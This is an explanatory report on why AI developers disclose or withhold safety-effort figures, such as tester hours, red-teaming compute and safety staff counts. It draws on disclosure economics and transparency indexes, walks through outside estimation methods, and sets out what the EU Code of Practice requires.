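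The researchers also made several indicators stricter and added new subjects, so a company could publish exactly what it had published before and lose points. In 2024 all nine returning companies prepared their own reports for the index, and in 2025 seven did. Those seven were 30% of the 23 companies the researchers approached, down from 74% the year before. For the other six companies in the 2025 edition, the researchers collected public information, partly with an AI agent. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

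However, some companies did publish less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the returning companies, scores fell most for Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14), while IBM's and Writer's rose. Anthropic lost five points and finished ahead of OpenAI. It earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, plus others that OpenAI did not. One of the two it missed was for the bug bounty.

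The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes a separate AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies' safety practices using public documents and a survey that the companies can answer. A good grade might reflect a large safety team, long testing or a well-written policy, and readers cannot tell which from the grade alone.

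## Why developers publish or withhold effort figures

Developers rarely explain why a system card leaves out testers' hours or the cost of testing. Some reasons are stated, meaning a developer gave them publicly or to researchers. Others are inferred, meaning outsiders worked them out from economic theory or company behavior. Inferred reasons may be correct, but no company has confirmed them.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) is the best record of the reasons developers give. It draws on several weeks of discussions about disclosure with 14 developers, by email and video call. Some developers had the information but cited trade secrets or legal exposure. Others did not have it, and producing it would have been costly. Large companies also struggled to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve a release. In a few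 cases someone else held the information, such as a computing supplier that knew how much energy the chips had used.

These conversations were about subjects such as training data and energy. None of the index's 100 indicators covers testers' hours or safety spending, so applying the same reasons to effort figures is an inference.

### Why theory predicts disclosure

Two economists argued that sellers who know their product's quality will usually reveal it, even if no law makes them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the number but can stay silent or be vague. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If there is no label, they conclude that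 the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data but not misreport it, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

In a simple example of this argument, three developers have safety effort scores of 9, 5 and 1 on an agreed scale. Readers know the three scores but not which developer has which, and they assume that each developer that doesn't publish has the average score of those that don't. If nobody publishes, readers assume each has a 5, so the developer with 9 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining two is then 3, so the developer with 5 gains by publishing too. Readers can then infer that the last developer has a 1, even if it publishes nothing. Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen even if developers don't care about safety, as long as they want readers to think well of them.

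### Costs and missing measurements

Unravelling can stop early if publishing harms the developer, perhaps by teaching rivals something useful. Robert Verrecchia showed this in 1983 with a model that Jiang (2025) works through in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides. Suppose publishing loses a developer 2.5 units. The developer with 9 still publishes and keeps 6.5. The developer with 5 would keep only 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets by staying silent alongside the developer with 1. It therefore stays silent, and readers can't tell the two apart.

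With only three developers, the outcome depends on what readers expect at the start. If they already assumed that any silent developer had an effort of 1, the developer with 5 would rather publish and keep 2.5. Verrecchia's model avoids this ambiguity by letting quality vary continuously along a bell curve. A firm discloses only if its quality u is above a threshold x, which solves

x − c = E[u | u ≤ x]

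Here c is the cost of disclosure, and the right-hand side is the average quality of the silent firms. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent. Solving the equation shows that a cost of half a standard deviation of quality keeps about 13% of firms silent, and doubling the cost to one standard deviation raises that share to about 68%.

A developer may also be silent because it has no figure. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information even when it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation, as Jiang presents it, is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Suppose that effort levels of 1, 5 and 9 are equally common, and that half of all developers, chosen at random, never measured theirs. The average effort in that half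 is 5. If publishing is free, developers that measured a 5 or a 9 will publish, leaving three silent developers with no figure for every one hiding a 1. Readers will then estimate a silent developer's effort at 4, which is three units too high for a developer hiding a 1.

The table shows how readers value a developer that has a figure, minus any cost of publishing.

| Effort | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 2.5 | Half have no figure | Both |
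|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Publishes, 9 | Publishes, 6.5 | Publishes, 9 | Publishes, 6.5 |
| 5 | Publishes, 5 | Silent, 3 | Publishes, 5 | Silent, 4.2 |
| 1 | Silent, 1 | Silent, 3 | Silent, 4 | Silent, 4.2 |

### Whether readers punish silence

Unravelling works only if readers notice that a figure is missing and think less of the developer for it. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can detect any withholding, but a reader who does not know that a company could report testers' hours will not notice that they are missing.

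People tend to be too trusting even when they can see that information is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 422 people play a game in which a sender saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent, so senders with low numbers earned more by hiding them. In theory, every sender with more than the lowest number should have revealed it. Over 45 rounds, play approached this theoretical result only in a group that learned the true number after every round, and not in a group that was given statistics on how often senders revealed each number. In the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) add that senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately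 on average.

People who read system cards get even less feedback than most of these players, because they seldom learn what a developer left out unless someone leaks it. Regulators and specialist journalists may be more sceptical than the players, since they read many cards and can compare them.

Outside pressure was clearest when whole documents were missing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. A missing number in a published card is much less noticeable. Stanford HAI also infers from the wide spread of index scores that transparency depends more on each company's priorities than on industry-wide incentives. If withholding information hurt every company, the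 scores should be closer together.

### Whether outsiders can check the figures

Grossman's result also requires claims that a third party can easily check, such as the number of oranges in a box. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to test, as is OpenAI's description of its jailbreak testing as "rigorous". A total of hours is more precise if the developer states what it includes, but checking it requires timesheets or invoices that outsiders do not have. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents and concluded that the evidence most important to a release decision often stays inside the company.

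A figure is easier to check when a developer also publishes its components. Bommasani and colleagues report that Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, trained its model on 1,024 A100 chips for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 GPU-hours. But running 1,024 chips continuously for 74 days comes to about 1.8 million GPU-hours, twice the stated total. The chips may have been in use only half the time, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

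Figures must also be comparable. If the developer with an effort of 1 could truthfully print a 9 by counting more kinds of work, readers who knew this would value a printed 9 at only 5, the average effort of the two developers that might have printed it. Publishing would no longer help the developer whose effort really was 9. AI developers have this latitude. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) points out that "red teaming" is not a well-defined practice and can mean any testing that might uncover harmful capabilities. A count of red teamers can therefore include people doing very different kinds of work.

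Vague definitions should discourage even honest companies from disclosing effort figures. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes Verrecchia's later result that a firm with more precise information loses more by withholding it and has a lower threshold for disclosure. The threshold should be higher for effort figures that could mean several things.

### Whether developers know their own effort

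Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they did not have the information requested for the index. Companies do have records or estimates of some safety effort, such as the testers' hours included in OpenAI's total for GPT-5 and Meta's red-teaming rates for Llama 2. Internal work is harder to total because salaried staff may not record how they divide their time between safety and other work.

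OpenAI's wording for GPT-6 Astra suggests that even computing records can be incomplete. The company said the 200,000 GPU-hours covered "one measured portion" of its automated red teaming. It probably did not measure the rest, although it may have measured more than it reported.

A company can also choose not to measure. Jin and colleagues cite research on sellers who avoid testing their products so that nobody can later demand the results. There is no evidence that an AI developer has done this with safety effort, but a company without records can truthfully tell a regulator that it has no figure. In Dye's model, as more firms obtain the information, investors become more suspicious of silence and more firms disclose. Getting developers to keep records could therefore lead to more disclosure, even if publishing remained voluntary.

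### Reasons to withhold

Developers have cited trade secrets as a reason for withholding details of their models. They may withhold effort figures for the same reason, but this is an inference, and it is more plausible for detailed figures than for totals. A breakdown of GPU-hours by search method could show a rival which methods a company finds worthwhile. A total for human testing would reveal something about the company's budget but almost nothing about how to copy its work.

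Concern about helping attackers is another inferred reason for withholding figures, since a low total might encourage people to look for weaknesses that testers had no time to find. But OpenAI has published a more sensitive number, the six hours that outside experts needed to jailbreak GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, so withholding a total of testers' hours on security grounds would be hard to justify.

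Developers cite legal risk mainly as a reason to withhold training data, which may contain copyrighted, private or illegal material. In one of the few public explanations, the German developer Aleph Alpha wrote that it could not share its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use. For effort figures, the legal risk is inferred. After an accident, a lawyer could present a small number of hours as evidence of carelessness. A large number could help the company's defence, so this risk should mainly discourage developers that did little testing from publishing their figures.

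A company may also withhold a figure because it could become a standard that the company later fails to meet. This reason is an inference, but OpenAI's experience with its 20% computing pledge gives any company reason to be cautious. Jin and colleagues describe a related theory in which a firm withholds good news because disclosing it would make later silence harder to explain. OpenAI does not seem to have felt bound by its total for GPT-5, since it published no equivalent for GPT-5.5.

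The lack of a shared definition could deter careful companies most from publishing figures, because a rival that counts more kinds of work can truthfully report a larger number. Companies may also withhold accurate figures because they look small. The 5,000 hours of outside testing for GPT-5 equal two and a half person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year, which sounds modest for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Both reasons are inferred, and a company would have little to gain by admitting the second.

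Companies also have several audiences that want different things. Bond et al. (presented in *Silence is Safest*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argue that a cautious firm may stay silent when it does not know what its audience prefers. If a developer announced that 10% of its staff worked on safety, some investors might see too much overhead and some campaigners might see too little commitment. If the developer says nothing, its fortunes depend less on what its audience prefers. The model also predicts that firms disclose less when rules require every disclosure to be fully public. This is consistent with developers telling Bommasani and colleagues that some of them share more with customers than they can with the public.

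### Reasons to publish

The only reason for publishing given in the 2024 index is customer demand. Some developers said they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent the products were. A large buyer may therefore be able to get effort figures missing from a system card by making them a condition of the contract.

Developers may also publish effort figures to gain trust, though this motive is inferred. Spelda and Stritecky argue that alignment training and red teaming cannot guarantee a model's safety, and that companies use visible security practices to make their claims acceptable to the public and regulators. If they are right, a large effort figure helps a company because it shows diligence even when the test results prove little. This is not evidence that any particular figure is misleading.

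The evidence about investors and recruits is weaker. In Jiang's models, the manager wants the highest price for the firm, and an AI company raising money has a similar interest in looking well run. But investors may care more about growth than testing hours. Some safety researchers do care about resources. Jan Leike, for example, complained publicly about a shortage of computing power when he left OpenAI. A company competing for such people could use a credible figure to reassure them, although none of the published figures appears in a document written mainly for recruits.

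A developer that tests heavily might also publish its figures to make its rivals' silence look bad. In the worked example, the developer with 9 has this effect whether or not it intends to. OpenAI's claim that it tested GPT-5.6 more intensively than any earlier release gives this idea little support, because it compared the model only with OpenAI's own earlier releases.

### What happened when researchers asked

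Researchers compiled the 2023 transparency index from information that companies had already made public. For the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues asked 19 developers to report on all 100 indicators themselves, and 14 agreed. On average, each of the 14 disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, for a total of 233 pieces of information that had not been public before. The average score rose from 37 to 58, with the new information contributing 14.2 points.

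The result shows that much of the earlier silence came from lacking a strong enough reason to publish, rather than from firm refusal. Companies had the information or could produce it within weeks. The index gave them a reason by listing every gap and attaching a public score, which also came closer to meeting Milgrom's condition that readers can detect withholding. Wan and colleagues add that companies developed internal processes for preparing their reports, which should have made answering easier the next time.

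The amount of new information varied widely between developers. It accounted for about half the points awarded to AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. OpenAI gained one point over its 2023 score, and its only new disclosure was about detecting machine-generated content. Five of the developers the researchers contacted did not submit reports. Those that did often disclosed what was easiest. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only four earned the point for evaluating intentional harm, such as disinformation. Some of the new information about labour was only that a company had not used outside data workers.

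Six companies newly disclosed how much computing power they had used to build their models, so at least some developers will publish a resource figure when researchers ask for it. They might be less willing to report how many hours testers worked, because computing figures tend to make a model sound impressive, while a low number of hours could make its developer look negligent.

The fall in scores in 2025 weakens the optimistic reading. Changes to the index explain part of it, but fewer companies also agreed to prepare reports. If the main obstacle in 2024 had been the one-off work of finding figures and getting them approved, companies that had already done that work should have found it easy to continue. The new indicators required some new work, so the effort involved could still explain the decline. But the decline suggests that companies can respond to a request from researchers one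 year without continuing to disclose in later years.

### Whether figures appear when they are flattering

The theory with a cost of disclosure suggests that developers publish effort figures when those figures make them look good. Some of the record fits this inference. OpenAI published its GPU-hours for GPT-5.6 alongside a claim of record intensity. Anthropic reported more than 3,000 hours of attacks on its prototype classifiers when no participant had found a universal jailbreak, so the figure made the defence look strong.

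Other figures don't fit this hypothesis. The six hours for GPT-5.5 were embarrassing, and Apollo's three days with Astra drew attention to how little time it had. Both figures concern work by outside evaluators, who could have published the numbers themselves. Jiang notes that firms are more likely to release bad news when other sources are also releasing bad news, which may explain why OpenAI included these two. The hypothesis therefore works better for numbers that only the developer holds. The 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra are an exception even among those, because the figure was lower than GPT-5.6's and OpenAI could have left it out. OpenAI may have expected most readers to find 200,000 impressive anyway.

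Published figures cannot show whether developers withhold low ones, because readers never see what was withheld. The published figures could also skew high because companies kept good records only for the campaigns they were proud of. Figures from companies that were required to publish would provide a better test. If those figures were much lower than the voluntary ones, that would support the hypothesis that developers withhold low figures. If the two were similar, missing records or slow internal approval would better explain the gaps.

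## Estimating safety staff and spending from outside

When system cards leave out effort figures, outsiders can try to estimate how many people a company employs on safety and how much it spends. They start from what the company discloses, then count staff profiles, research papers or job postings, or rely on leaks. Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff from 2025 and 2026 range from 15 people to about 200, largely because they define safety staff differently.

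### What companies disclose about staff

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company temporarily moved "roughly 150 product engineers" to security, reliability and privacy work. The move was part of an effort that began in early April, after Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, but Anthropic does not say how many. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

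Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which takes the figure from the company's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. The 150 engineers would be 2.8% of that headcount. Their share in April was probably higher, because the company was growing fast and likely had fewer employees then. If all 150 stayed for ten weeks, they worked about 29 person-years, or around 0.5% of what 5,300 people work in a year. Some of that was not safety effort, since reliability work includes keeping a product online for paying customers, and Anthropic does not report how much was.

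OpenAI's figure emerged in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, where board member Zico Kolter testified. The live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Kolter described several teams. The safety systems team builds guardrails and runs evaluations, the preparedness team applies OpenAI's framework for severe risks, and the alignment team helps train models to act on human values. A model policy team writes the rules for how models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations. The list shows what work the company counts as safety, but not how many of the 200 people do each kind.

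The public version of Anthropic's October 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but does not give a budget or the share of staff working on safety. Parts of it are redacted, though all full-time employees can read the full version.

### What safety costs

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus did not disclose how much the company spent on safety research, although a prospectus contains detailed accounts. In the draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Those categories overlap, since safety work consists largely of staff and computing power.

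Company accounts usually have the same problem. They group costs by what the company bought or by broad functions such as research, so a safety researcher's salary is counted in a much larger total. The Indian Express reports in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* that the draft put Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. Neither total shows how much was spent on safety.

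Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate computing power. It also gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation, which helps outsiders estimate the company's safety effort. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For research and development led by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

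An outsider can combine the 6% with the accounts. The Indian Express, in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, gives the company's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion. If a fraction r of that went to research and development, the computing power for safety cost about:

0.06 × r × $8.95 billion

That comes to $134 million if r is 25% and $403 million if it is 75%. The value of r is a guess, but it must be well below 100% because customers' use of Claude takes a lot of computing power. The calculation also assumes that one week in July was typical of the six months before it.

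Including salaries requires further guesses. If Anthropic had 200 safety staff who each cost $1 million a year, they would add $100 million over six months, bringing the total to $234 million to $503 million. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17.0 billion, so safety would make up 1.4% to 3.0% of operating costs. This range reflects only the uncertainty about r. It would change with a different number of staff, or if it included the computing power for monitoring customers' use, which may not be part of the 6%.

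The amount of money spent on safety can also rise while the share stays the same. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. If r and the 6% both stayed the same, Anthropic spent more on safety computing in those three months than in the previous six.

### Counting named staff

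To estimate staff numbers directly, an outsider first decides which jobs count as safety, then lists everyone who seems to hold one, using team pages, LinkedIn profiles and the names on research papers. The outsider then removes people who have left, converts part-time safety work into full-time equivalents (FTEs), and divides the result by the company's total staff.

Outside estimates of safety staff mainly err by missing people whose safety role is not visible. An engineer who builds filters for dangerous requests may have the title "software engineer", and many staff have no public profile. Out-of-date profiles cause a smaller error in the other direction, because people who have left can still appear to work at the company.

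Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 604 full-time-equivalent staff were working on technical AI safety at 67 active organisations, including companies, universities, charities and government bodies. The figures for AI developers were 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, which together make up 15% of the total. The largest entry is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50. The table has no entry for xAI.

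McAleese described each number as "an intuitive guess" based on team pages, LinkedIn and the organisation's published work. When a reader was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he said he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. He accepted that a company could have many other staff who sometimes worked on safety, and that leaving them out could make its total much too low. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40.

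One reader also noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for past years since his first analysis in 2022. The reader argued that if McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years, the current total could need to rise by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that part of the change came from adding organisations to his list. He had also begun to assume that each organisation had always been its present size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The upward revisions are therefore weaker evidence that the current total is too low than they first appear.

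### Why one count is 15 and another 200

Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) arrived at much higher numbers for the leading companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, on 18 March, she suggested that the people responsible for AI safety at these companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight, though she called her count "a rough estimate". An anonymous summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives her count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

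According to Mentat, Olson does not disclose in the column how she counted or which jobs she included. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those numbers are part of the 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. Kolter's evidence supports the figure for OpenAI but may not be independent, because both numbers could have come from the company.

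McAleese's total for the same companies, without xAI, is 85. OpenAI accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between his total and Olson's. Olson's apparent total for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is 2.4 times McAleese's, while her figure for OpenAI is about 13 times his. Growth between the two estimates explains little of the difference. McAleese models the technical safety field as growing by 21% a year, or about 10% in the roughly six months before Olson's column. He separately lists people in policy and governance, including ten at OpenAI. The table below adds those ten, doubles the total to allow for people he missed, and then adds the growth.

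| Adjustment | People at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| McAleese's technical safety staff, 2025 | 15 |
| Add his ten governance staff | 25 |
| Double the total for people he may have missed | 50 |
| Add half a year's growth at 21% a year | 55 |
| Reported safety staff, 2026 | About 200 |

Even after a generous allowance for missed people, about 145 remain unexplained. The most likely reason is that the two figures define safety staff differently. McAleese counted researchers, while Kolter's description includes people who build guardrails, write behaviour rules and investigate misuse. OpenAI may also have hired faster than the rest of the field, but even if its safety staff had doubled in those six months, the adjusted total would be only 100. The smaller number is more useful for judging how much research OpenAI does on controlling future models, and the larger one for judging how many people help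 to make its current products safe.

An even wider definition would also raise Olson's total. Including the 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy would give the four companies 523 safety staff, or 4.8%. The date of the count matters as well, because those engineers moved only weeks after her column appeared and most had probably gone back by the summer.

The denominator causes a different problem because it includes people in sales, finance and other jobs unrelated to building models. A company that hires 1,000 salespeople lowers its safety share without doing any less safety work. Mentat notes that three days after Olson's column, news reports said OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount during 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by almost half.

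Olson also wrote that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" compared with the money companies spend on making models more powerful. A staff count can't establish this by itself, since much of the cost of AI is computing power. Anthropic's 6% is a share of computing for research and development, while Olson's 3.4% is a share of all employees at four companies, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

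### Counting authors of safety papers

Research papers name their authors, who are easier to check than job titles. An outsider can collect the safety papers a company published in a given period and count only the authors who work there, once each, however many papers they wrote. A stricter version credits each author with only a fraction of a paper, so that an engineer who helped with one experiment does not count as much as a full-time safety researcher.

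The method's main error is that it counts only work the company chooses to publish. If a company published half as many papers, its safety staff would seem to shrink even if nobody left. The problem is worst for people who defend products in use, because describing their work could help attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the redactions in its roadmap. OpenAI could have many investigators who appear on few papers, while a small interpretability team might publish often.

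Counts of academic profiles have a related weakness, because researchers choose their own labels. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, who listed AI governance as an interest. By 2025 there were more than 300. He reasonably treats this as evidence that the field has grown, but some of the increase could come from people who had worked on the subject for years and only recently added the label.

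Combining papers with staff profiles gives a way to estimate how many people both methods miss. Ecologists use the same technique to estimate animal populations. If one list has a names, the other has b, and c names are on both, the estimated total is:

N = a × b / c

Suppose an outsider finds 60 safety staff through profiles and 40 through papers, with 24 people on both lists. The lists contain 76 different people, and the formula gives a total of 100 (60 × 40 ÷ 24), so about 24 people are on neither. The formula assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. But researchers who publish probably also have more visible profiles, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The formula also cannot count staff who have no chance of appearing on either list.

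### Counting job postings

Companies advertise their vacancies, though they keep many other facts about their staff private. Epoch AI archives job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI daily, so outsiders can study listings that the companies have since removed. An outsider could estimate the share of vacancies that are for safety work by reading each job description, applying a fixed definition of safety, counting each vacancy once, and dividing the number of safety vacancies by the total open at the time. Repeating this every month would show whether the share was changing.

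*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of open roles in sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. This supports the concern about denominators, because if a company hires mostly salespeople, the safety share of its staff will fall unless it also hires many safety staff.

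Denain and Hutcheson do not report what share of job listings were for safety roles, and the research share is a poor substitute. OpenAI had 21 openings for designing its own chips, which made up 3% of its listings. That implies roughly 700 openings in total, of which about 50 were in research. Many of those 50 could have had nothing to do with safety, and some of the other 650 could have been safety jobs listed under engineering, policy or security.

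The main error is treating vacancies as staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or new with no members yet. One listing may lead to ten hires or none. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 150 (3%) work on safety, and 500 vacancies, of which 50 (10%) are in safety. If it fills every vacancy with one person, the safety share of its staff rises only to 3.6%.

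Even that increase could hide a decline. If 50 safety staff had just resigned, filling every job would only return the team to its earlier size of 200, and the safety share would still be below the 4.0% it was before the resignations. An outsider who looked only at the postings would see that a tenth of the vacancies were in safety and might conclude that the company was expanding its safety work.

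OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary from July 2026 on an OECD website, states that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse of its models. The misuse ranged from nuclear weapons to financial fraud, which a bank or an online shop would also hire people to prevent. A reader cannot tell from this count alone how much the 32 hires would add, because that depends on how many specialists Anthropic already had and how many had left.

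Comparisons between companies are even harder, because companies differ in what they outsource. xAI advertised 27 roles producing or labelling data, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no dedicated roles for human labellers. Denain and Hutcheson say that other companies also use many human labellers but tend to outsource the work or make the hiring less visible. Similarly, a company that employs content moderators or red teamers directly could seem to invest more in safety than one that pays a contractor for the same work.

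### Leaks and former staff

People inside a company can report things that no public record contains, such as requests for resources that managers turned down. A reader of such an account needs to establish what the person could have known, which team and date the claim refers to, and whether an independent source supports it. The main error is selection bias, because former employees with complaints have more reason to talk than those who left happily, and journalists are more likely to report a resignation than the arrival of a replacement.

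Reports of safety staff leaving OpenAI in 2024 show how a claim can grow as people repeat it. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published in Fortune, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In October, Fortune wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left by August. The second article may repeat the first, so it may not be independent confirmation.

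The October wording also covers a larger group of people. If OpenAI hypothetically had 160 safety staff, of whom 40 worked on AGI safety, and half of those 40 left, it would lose 20 people, or 12.5% of its safety staff. A reader of the October article could reasonably think it had lost 80. Neither version shows whether OpenAI replaced those who left.

Accounts of a team's resources can be stronger evidence than counts of departures. Fortune, for example, reported that OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the resources it had promised, based on several people who described the same shortage. Some leaks repeat what a company has already told its staff, so they are reliable about the event itself. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, reported in 2024 that OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its preparedness team, to a different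 role. This showed that the team had lost its leader, but not whether it had shrunk. Kolter still included a preparedness team in his description two years later.

Court evidence gives outsiders statements that lawyers can challenge. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024 after it disbanded her AGI readiness team. The superalignment team closed in the same period. Counting teams would show two losses, but Kolter told the court that other teams had taken on some of the research, which could mean most of it or very little. Outsiders could test his claim by checking how many former members of both teams stayed at OpenAI and what they now work on.

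Campbell had lost her team and Kolter helps to oversee OpenAI, so they had reasons to see the matter differently. Their accounts are most useful on the point they agree on, that OpenAI closed the teams.

### Trends and levels

All these methods miss people, which can distort a comparison between companies if they miss a larger share at one than at the other. McAleese found 40 safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. If he found 80% of Anthropic's safety staff but only 40% of Google DeepMind's, the true numbers were 50 and 75, so Google DeepMind had more. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, and some people who do safety work for its models may be in other parts of Google, where an outsider is less likely to find them.

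An estimate that misses the same proportion each time still gives the correct trend within one company. Suppose an outsider always finds 40% of Google DeepMind's safety staff, and counts 30 one year and 45 the next. The true number has gone from 75 to about 113, so both counts are far too low, but the 50% growth is correct. These methods are therefore best used for measuring trends, provided that the same person applies the same definition to the same sources each time.

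McAleese's data set does not yet provide such a trend for any company, because it gives each organisation one size for all years. His estimates of technical safety staff across the whole field rose from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, or 26% a year. Some of that increase comes from finding more organisations, so the field may have grown more slowly.

Trends within a company can also mislead when the company changes how it organises or describes its work. If OpenAI moved 20 alignment researchers into product teams, a count based on team pages would fall by 20, even if they all continued the same research. A new publication policy could similarly distort a count based on papers. Temporary moves are even harder to detect. The 150 engineers whom Anthropic reassigned in April probably did not change their job titles or publish safety papers, and the company did not need to advertise vacancies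 to move them. Outsiders learned of the reassignment because Anthropic announced it months later.

Automation makes even an accurate staff count harder to interpret. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons with the bug bounties for its biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The comparison covers one kind of attack, and Anthropic ran it on its own system. But if such tools work as well elsewhere, a company could do more testing with fewer red teamers, and outsiders counting its staff would see only that the team had shrunk.

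## What standard reporting of safety effort would require

Outsiders have to estimate safety staff and testing hours largely because the main AI rules do not require developers to publish these figures. A rule can require a developer to provide resources for safety testing, keep records of those resources, show the records to a regulator, or publish them. A developer can have any one of these duties without the others.

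### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating effort, through a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary but may shape what other countries expect of developers. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, because the Act treats those models as posing "systemic risk".

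The chapter *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers that sign it to keep assessing whether their safeguards work, including after release, and to give evaluation teams adequate time, staff, engineering support and computing power. Adequate time is usually cited as at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods, though this is guidance rather than a fixed minimum. SecureBio had about 15 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra, the November 2026 successor to GPT-6 Astra. This does not show that OpenAI fell short, because the 20 days include time to design tests, and SecureBio had already used some of its tests on earlier models. Other teams may also have had longer.

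Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the report covers external evaluations, and signatories should also describe the access and resources that evaluators had. They must keep records of their safety work for at least ten years. But the overview adds that they publish only summaries, and only when publication is needed to reduce risks. The public may therefore never see a figure for safety effort, and even the AI Office may receive a description without a total of hours.

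Some models may have no outside testing to report. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exemptions from the code's requirement for independent evaluators. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Unless the developer states which exemption it used, a reader who finds no hours of outside testing in the report cannot tell whether any took place.

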